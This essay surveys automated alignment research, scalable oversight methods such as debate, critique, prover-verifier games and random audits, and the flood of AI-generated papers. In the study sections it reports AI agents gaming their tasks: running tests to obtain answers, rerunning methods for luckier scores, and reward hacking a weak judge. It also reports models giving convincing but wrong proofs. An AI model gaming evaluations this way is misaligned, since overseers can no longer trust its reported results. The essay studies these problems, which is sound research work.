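Nobody can directly measure how a very capable system will behave when the stakes are high, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Combining the evidence is also difficult, because papers, like AI reviewers, can share the same error. If ten papers that call a system safe all depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, there is at least a 10% chance that they all fail together, and another hundred papers with the same assumption would not lower that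 minimum.

AI-written research may also contain errors that people are bad at spotting. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Some mistakes are also so odd that a human reviewer might not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model know it is being tested.

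### Plausible but wrong

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), the AI safety theorist Abram Demski reported asking models to solve technical problems and getting back proofs that looked plausible but assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled Demski for a while, and the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1 took longer to find. Demski concluded that when the convincing answer and the correct one differed, models gave the convincing one. Demski feared that a laboratory might accept a convincing but false solution to alignment and then build a much more powerful system.

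A commenter objected that an AI system that produces slop simply doesn't work very well. Its ideas for improving AI should then fail as often as its ideas for making it safe, and it would never produce anything dangerously powerful. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable, and discard changes that don't. A safety measure that works today but fails in a later, stronger system would also pass a quick test.

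Demski's experience with proofs is out of date. AI systems have since solved hundreds of open problems, many with formal proofs. But mathematics has unusually good checks, and Demski had suggested asking a model for a machine-checkable version of any doubtful proof. There is no such version of an argument that a safety measure will keep working in a system nobody has built yet, so the reply to the commenter still holds.

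### How much of the work can be checked?

Carlsmith is more optimistic because much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Researchers can train a model to misbehave, try a remedy and count how often the misbehaviour returns. They can also repeat experiments as fast as their computers can run them and look inside the model, which gives them better access to their subject than most neuroscientists have.

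Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputations and the reviewers who read it. Trust in the process behind AI work would rest on studies of how models behave across tasks. Researchers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems they can't mark.

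Bowkis and colleagues doubt that last step. Good results on the first two levels are evidence about the third only if the third resembles them, and nobody can confirm that it does without marking its answers. Carlsmith suggests automating the checkable research first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. This order seems sensible, though planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones.

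AI systems have now done some of the checkable research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents a problem with a numerical score: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The score is

(trained model − weak model)/(ideal model − weak model),

where each term is an accuracy and the ideal model is the strong one trained on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right, the ideal 80% and the trained model 75%, the score is 0.75. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five, at a cost of about $18,000.

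The result was less impressive outside the original task. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says this was the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The agents also gamed the task. On coding problems, one ran the programs against tests to get the answers it was supposed to learn from the weak model. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

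In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents produced 1,601 training methods. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, and they also worked on tests the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on those seven the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

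Luck may also have inflated the winning score, because the winner was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would on average be about eight points too high. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had exploited this effect by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The results on unseen tests are the most convincing part of the study because fresh tests correct for luck.

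The study's check for side effects was weaker. It rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but it used only 200 questions to test instruction following, so it could miss a drop of about 11 points. All ten winning methods passed even though they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out only a collapse.

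Another version of the paper has a more exact title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The failure was well characterized because people had already decided what counted as deception and built tests for it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes the design of such tests as conceptual research, because there is no comparable way to check whether a new test is good. The two studies are strong evidence that AI can do research once someone supplies a trustworthy score, but they leave open who will judge the scores.

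### Debate and critique

One way to help a judge is to have AI systems argue with each other. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable systems defend opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether AI debates help people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started, by design, with a mistaken view of the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the right claim 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Their accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one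 answer, which was wrong half the time.

Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, while one-sided advice did not. But people chose between only two answers, and with about a hundred people in each experiment, an accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but apparently lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

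A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve coding and logic problems, a second criticise the answer and a weaker third decide whether it was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

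Debate can also help keep a model from learning to write incorrect answers that its judge marks highly. When a weaker AI judge marks a model's work during training, the model gradually learns to write whatever gets high marks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that the judge's marks on mathematics problems kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic largely prevented the decline. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers marked answers against the correct solutions.

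The critic could use at most 150 words for its objections. Without a limit, it learned to win by writing more, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The limit is tolerable for pointing out a mistake in algebra but would rule out many serious objections to a philosophical argument.

Nearly all these tests used questions with known answers, since researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether debate had helped. Irving also co-wrote Bowkis's paper, which expresses doubt that existing forms of debate can handle a safety assessment. Debate narrows a dispute to a point small enough for the judge to settle. In alignment research, that point may be how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, which experts also dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to find the simpler points on which their disagreement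 depends. This removes the incentive to win by persuasion, but the judge must still be able to settle those points.

### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. A good procedure lets the prover convince the verifier of true claims but gives it little chance of doing so for false ones.

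In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues turned this into a training game in which a model learned to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that people short of time also found these solutions easier to check. The people had taken no part in the game, so the result suggests that what helps a small model may also help a hurried referee.

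A model that has to be both right and easy to check can lose accuracy, a loss called the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to verify. In its experiments, the rewriting made the text clearer without reducing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured how much it helps people.

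This kind of training also depends on knowing which solutions are correct. Otherwise, a model could learn to make its arguments easy to accept instead of easy to check, which is the problem that worried Demski. A clear argument is still useful in a conceptual field, because readers can at least find the step they doubt.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler rule. Before running an experiment, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if the two differed. This stops an agent from inventing a justification afterwards. But one person would need about 530 hours to read all 1,601 papers at 20 minutes each.

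### Random audits

When people can't read everything, they can read a random sample closely. Let p be the share of claims that are wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no error is

(1 − p)^n.

Suppose an auditor checks 60 claims and finds no errors. If 5% of all the claims were wrong, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For any reasonably large sample of n claims with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would have to check 300 claims and find no errors. A single error among the original 60 would raise the limit from about 5% to nearly 8%.

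The sample an audit needs does not grow with the amount of research. Checking 60 claims gives the same assurance about the error rate among 200,000 claims as among 2,000, so audits can keep up with growing volume in a way that full review can't. The number of undetected errors still grows, since a 5% error rate means 100 errors in 2,000 claims and 10,000 in 200,000.

The rule assumes that auditors recognise an error when they see one. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 60 shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. Nobody knows what share of errors auditors would notice in conceptual claims, so the calculation is least reliable where automatic checks are missing.

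Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent experts would choose a piece of a company's AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

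Such audits might make researchers read AI output more carefully, because anyone could be audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. However, they report no trial of the audits themselves, and a team can understand its work and still be wrong.

Random audits are good at finding common faults but very poor at finding a single decisive one. Suppose a safety assessment contains 10,000 claims, and one of them, if false, would overturn the conclusion. A random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. If an auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that this claim was false, finding all 60 sampled claims sound should lower that estimate only to 9.95%. To have a 95% chance of catching the error, the auditor would need to check 9,500 claims.

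Checking every claim that the conclusion depends on makes more sense. If there are 40, this takes less time than the random sample. But someone has to identify them, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that an AI system asked to choose the key papers would itself have to be trusted. The decisive error may also be an unstated assumption shared by every paper, which an auditor would miss even after checking all 10,000 claims.

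## Which systems could help researchers find and absorb what matters?

A mathematician who trusted every manuscript in OpenAI's October release would still have to decide which ones to read. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, an essay by machine-learning theorists, argues that peer review exists mainly to help with that choice, because attention is scarce. The essay suggests letting machines check correctness so that reviewers can focus on what a result teaches and whether it is interesting. Readers would still need ways to choose among the papers that pass and to understand them with less reading.

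### Search and recommendation

AI search already works well. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. ChatGPT pointed him to a paper that had solved it. With Mark Sellke of OpenAI, Sawhney then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. By February 2026, AI had helped get about 100 of the 1,179 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding earlier work, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Google's Gemini found the answer to one of them in a passing remark in a 1981 paper.

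So a correct result can sit unread for decades and still be useful once someone looks for it. But Sawhney had a precise question, whereas a recommendation system has to help people who don't yet know what they need.

Many such systems rely on what other readers chose, which tends to concentrate attention. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which some 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands. When listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads, and different songs became popular in different groups. The experiment didn't test papers, but a download count would tempt a hurried researcher in much the same way.

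Spreading readers out has a cost too, because colleagues then have less in common to discuss. Take again a specialty in which 50 people each read 100 of the year's 1,000 good papers:

| How people choose their 100 papers | Papers nobody reads | Papers two colleagues have both read |
|---|---|---|
| All read the same top 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Each reads 100 at random | about 5 | 10 |
| All read the same 20, and each reads 80 others at random | about 14 | about 27 |

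The third method provides most of both benefits, but it stops working as output grows because, with 10,000 papers, it would leave about two-thirds unread.

A personal AI reader could do better than chance with the other 80. It would read every new paper and report the few that are relevant to one researcher's work. At the price of AAAI's AI reviews, under a dollar each, a model could read all of arXiv's September submissions for about $40,000, and thousands of researchers could share the cost. The records of arXiv visits from Bing suggest that AI search can broaden reading. But if these AI readers all run on the same model, they may favor the same papers, and the personal lists could closely resemble a single ranking.

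A ranking also needs some sign of which papers are better. *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending* argues that AI will even out differences in what research costs and how credible it looks. Once every paper has thorough robustness checks, they no longer make a paper stand out.

Authors would try to game any ranking that affected their careers. If it relied on the text, they could run the ranking model themselves and rewrite the abstract until it scored well, or add a paragraph for each neighbouring field so that the paper seemed relevant to everyone. If it relied on downloads, they could have agents download their papers. Recommendations from named people are harder to fake, but they favour authors whom those people already know. Reserving a few places on every list for randomly chosen papers would give unknown authors a chance and show how much the ranking misses.

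### Can a summary replace the paper?

In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for claims that had become broader. For example, "the drug reduced pain in the patients we studied" might become "the drug reduces pain", or even advice to prescribe it. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in ones written by people. Most models overgeneralised even when told to be accurate.

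Companies have since replaced those models, so the percentages are probably out of date. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so we can't assume that later models fixed the problem. Scientists often write their own titles in the same broad style, so not every broad sentence is a serious mistake. The equivalent in mathematics would be a summary that leaves out one of a theorem's conditions, which can make a true statement false.

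AI search tools that write an overview of many papers sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Tay adds that the tools copy small errors from the index they search. Having a second model check the overview may not help much, because AI reviewers are poor at catching misrepresented citations.

Even a small error rate makes a mistake likely in a long overview. If a tool misstates one paper in 20, an overview of 50 papers has a 92% chance of misstating at least one. That is tolerable for someone deciding what to read, because they will usually notice the mistake when they open the paper. Someone who reads the overview instead of the papers may repeat the mistake in their own work.

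Expert syntheses also give people a common text. Geden et al. (2025) discuss how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) might use AI to find literature, assess it and communicate its reports. They point out that these reports not only summarise research but also create a shared basis of reality for people who have to act on climate change. If each government asked its own chatbot for a summary, the summaries might be decent, but governments would no longer be arguing about the same document.

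### Papers that machines can query

The research paper has not always been the standard unit of science. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* describes how Isaac Newton's *Principia* combined ideas from about two decades, whereas journals let scientists publish smaller findings quickly. Charles Darwin complained that he could hardly make his theory "scientific for a Journal" without giving facts.

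Some researchers want to divide the paper further. In *AI Allows More Diversity in the Forms of Social Science*, the political scientist Kevin Munger objects that a PDF ties the literature review, theory, methods and results into one fixed story. Munger proposes a formal system that tracks theoretical and empirical components separately. In mathematics, Eduardo Sontag expects journals to disappear, perhaps replaced by living structures that link definitions and theorems.

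Suppose studies of sleep and memory were published as records containing the claim, the group of people covered, the size of the effect, the data and the code. A reader could ask for every study of teenagers and get a table without opening any papers. If someone found a mistake in a dataset that 300 studies had used, a computer could rerun all 300 analyses overnight and list the conclusions that changed.

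Mathematics already has part of a record that machines can query across a whole field. Lean records exactly which earlier results each theorem depends on, and Lean-verified mathematics now has a registry called Palomar. In other fields, many papers come with data and code, but such a record is still mostly a proposal.

Authors may not cooperate, and hardly any who wrote the surge of Global Burden of Disease papers shared their code. Rerunning an analysis shows only that the code gives the reported number. It won't reveal that a bad study design made the number wrong. If a field standardised all its data and code, it would probably get many more formulaic papers, as public health did, unless it stopped rewarding people for each result.

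### Where people sort results together

The Erdős problems site helps researchers find new solutions by giving every problem its own page. People know where to post a solution, and the page's readers already know the question. Visitors quickly spot repetition, as Barreto and Price discovered, but when Tao wrote about the site, no expert had yet vouched for many of its AI-generated proofs.

Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples has built a site for AI-generated mathematics in general. In *ProofForum* (2026), he compares it to GitHub. Someone posts a machine-written proof, and others can repair a gap, point out that the result is already known, explain the main idea or certify that the proof seems right. The site would credit each contribution separately. It would also record what machines have already tried, so that ten groups don't repeat the same failed attempt.

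Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of questions in group theory, and is open about not having checked every detail. This is reasonable as an experiment, but if everyone did the same, ProofForum would become another backlog of unchecked proofs. The site should be judged by how many of its proofs someone other than the poster has read to the end.

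Two more sites appeared this autumn. Hexagon, a repository still in testing, accepts research-level mathematics and theoretical computer science after automatic screening and a check by a human moderator, but does no peer review. Its labels show how much of the text a person wrote and how much of the work a person understands. The labels help readers judge whether anyone can answer questions about a proof, though an author can fully understand a worthless paper. MathHelm (2026), which a committee of mathematicians introduced on Tao's blog in November, is a place to discuss AI-generated papers such as OpenAI's.

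People are depositing work on Hexagon. By 10 November, its numbering for the month had reached at least 260, which suggests several hundred deposits a month if the numbers run in order. Its *Quantum Physics* page listed 20 works. These counts do not show whether anyone is reading the work.

All these sites depend on the same experts' time. If 25 people understand a subject and each can spare two hours a week, the field has 50 hours a week to share among ProofForum, MathHelm, the Erdős site and its journals. A question is more likely to get an answer if the experts all look in one place, so adding another site could easily make answers less likely.

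A single person can sometimes help more quickly. The day after OpenAI's release, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow posted a list of the results of most interest to theoretical computer scientists. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) includes 103 of the 372 groups of results and marks those with a Lean proof. A reader in that field could skip nearly three-quarters of the release, but studying the rest at the pace of First Proof's referees would still take about 155 days.

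### Publishing first and selecting afterwards

Journals usually select papers before publishing them. In *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, Goldman (2026) argues that mathematicians no longer need journals, and reviews five functions of journals listed by the publishing analyst Michael Clarke. arXiv already makes results available and records who was first. Goldman now trusts an AI check of a proof more than a human referee's, including Goldman's own. Mathematicians also don't need journals to choose what to read, because they hear about new work from arXiv, colleagues and seminars long before a journal accepts it.

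*Advances in Mathematics* took a median of 12.2 months to accept a paper after submission, and the *Annals of Applied Probability* took 17 months, according to American Mathematical Society figures that Goldman cites. By comparison, the new theorem about the zeta function was out of date after 45 days.

That leaves the fifth function, giving hiring and promotion committees a mark of quality. Goldman thinks committees should stop relying on it but admits to having no idea what should replace it. Until committees have a replacement, young mathematicians would take a large risk by giving up journals.

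Gubinelli (2026), in *A living scientific record*, proposes keeping journals as one of several ways to select research. Each result would stay linked to the reviews, objections, comparisons and explanations that followed it, and every reviewer would state what they had examined. A reader could then start with the shortest good explanation and go back to the original only if necessary. This seems the most useful of the broad proposals for reducing reading, because one person's work on a hard paper would help all later readers. However, it depends on people writing those explanations, and they currently get little credit for doing so. Morris (2026), in *Let’s stop writing papers…*, also wants mathematicians to produce more kinds of work than journal papers.

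Overlay journals already provide part of such a system. They select and review papers that stay on a preprint server. *Discrete Analysis*, which Gowers and others launched in 2016, does this with arXiv papers. This model saves money and spares readers the wait for publication, but it saves little expert time because referees still have to read every serious submission.

Continually updated reviews are older still. Since 1994, Stanisław Radziszowski has revised a survey of small Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics, so newcomers can read one document instead of hundreds. But a survey like this may depend on one devoted person. AI could draft the updates, though someone who knows the subject would have to check that each new result belonged in the survey and was described correctly.

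Institutions could also pay people to read. In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the total combines money and resources and will support workshops, conferences and work on standards for reviewing AI-assisted results. OpenAI's share is $5 million. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that this is about $7,000 per manuscript, or perhaps seven days of an expert's time at consultants' rates.

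Seven days is more than four times the day and a half that First Proof's referees spent on each solution, though not all the money will pay for reading. The $5 million comes to about $13,400 per result, at least 13 times what Leech and colleagues estimated each one cost to generate. If companies release ten times as many results next year, a fund of the same size would pay for less than a day on each manuscript.

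### Where would the extra papers go?

arXiv received 4,040 mathematics papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, doubts that journals can absorb an increase of that size, and expects January 2027 to bring more than twice as many papers as January 2026. Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, estimates being able to produce two papers a day on minor but useful questions, and to read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle.

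Craven compares journal publication to a stamp that people need to get jobs and grants. An AI company needs neither and gets more from a press release, so Craven asks why the output of language models should go to journals at all. It could stay in repositories, and referees could save their time for people whose careers depend on the stamp.

Separate servers for AI-generated papers already exist. Monperrus's *preprint servers of AI generated papers* describes ai.vixra.org, which opened in March 2025 with very few checks, and aiXiv, which had no working platform when Monperrus wrote. But it is hard to say which papers belong on such servers. In Craven's own opening example, a mathematician devises the whole proof and uses AI to search the literature, test a lemma and speed up a program. She finishes in half the time and still needs a journal's approval. If most of the growth in papers comes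 from people like her, keeping fully machine-written papers out of journals will not reduce referees' work much.

Craven also explains why the supply of referees may shrink. Mathematicians referee because they want others to referee their papers, so they have less reason to referee papers written by a model, which will never referee in return. Editors often look for referees among people who have published on the topic, but they may now find someone who had a model write their papers and can't judge the subject. Editors who notice this will send even more requests to the experts they know.

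### Should people write less and judge more?

In November 2025 Munger brought together editors of political science, communication and sociology journals to discuss how peer review could survive. *Peer Review 2027* (Munger, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes four states the system could settle into. According to a user-generated review of the paper, these are a free-for-all, a ban on AI, AI for editors and reviewers only, and more AI in writing together with more human effort in evaluation. The editors recommend the last.

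Munger's summary on Substack gives the main argument against restricting authors. Editors can enforce a rule against plagiarism because they can prove that someone copied a passage. A rule against AI would be much harder to enforce, and authors who broke it would publish more than those who obeyed. Munger would therefore let authors use AI, and would put more money and prestige into evaluation. AI could do narrow jobs for a journal, such as checking that an author's code produces the published results. If output keeps growing, Munger would consider submission fees, but does not yet endorse caps.

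But the same argument applies to reviewers. A tired reviewer can also break a rule against using AI, as many did at ICML, and editors will often have trouble proving it. Human evaluation will probably continue only if reviewers gain something by reviewing papers themselves. Payment would help, and so would named reviews that a hiring committee could read. The editors also want journals to collect data on submissions and reviewers and revise their rules as they learn, which is sensible whichever of the four states occurs.

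### A batch of 1,000 correct papers

Suppose 1,000 correct papers arrive in a field with 200 active researchers, and the field combines the best of these tools. The software for each step exists, but the combined system and the hours below are invented.

An AI system first groups papers that concern the same result. If the 1,000 papers overlap as much as OpenAI's October manuscripts did, they contain about 515 separate results. The system summarises each result and compares it with earlier work. Two curators then choose 100 for a closer look and add 20 at random from the rest. Specialists judge these 120, pick the 30 that matter most and write explanations for their colleagues.

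| Stage | What people do | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Check 60 of the AI's decisions, at ten minutes each | 10 |
| First selection | Two curators spend six minutes each on every summary | 103 |
| Expert judgement | One specialist spends three hours on each of 120 results | 360 |
| Explanation | One specialist spends 40 hours on each of 30 results | 1,200 |
| Learning | 200 researchers study ten explanations each, at two hours apiece | 4,000 |
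| Total | | 5,673 |

For comparison, having one expert spend a day and a half reading each of the 1,000 papers would take 12,000 hours, and only one person would know each paper. Here, about 67 people learn each of the 30 results.

Choosing what to read takes 473 hours, or 8% of the total, so a perfect ranking would save no more than that. If AI wrote good explanations and specialists needed only ten hours to check each one, the field would save another 900 hours. The largest item, 4,000 hours, would remain because researchers spend that time learning the mathematics.

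The first three stages and the explanations take about 209 working days per batch. At theHigherGeometer's rate of roughly $1,000 a day, that costs about $209,000, so OpenAI's $5 million would pay for about 24 batches. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding specialists who have the time and are willing to do the work.

The curators will also miss things. Suppose 40 of the 515 results matter, and 32 of them are among the curators' 100. The random 20 have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the other eight. After ten batches, though, the field would have found about four important results that the curators had passed over among 200 chosen at random. That would be enough to show that the curators are missing important results, and perhaps what kind.

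With 10,000 papers instead of 1,000, the curators would need about 1,000 hours just to read the summaries, and the specialists would have ten times as many promising results to judge. The 200 researchers would still have time for only ten explanations each.
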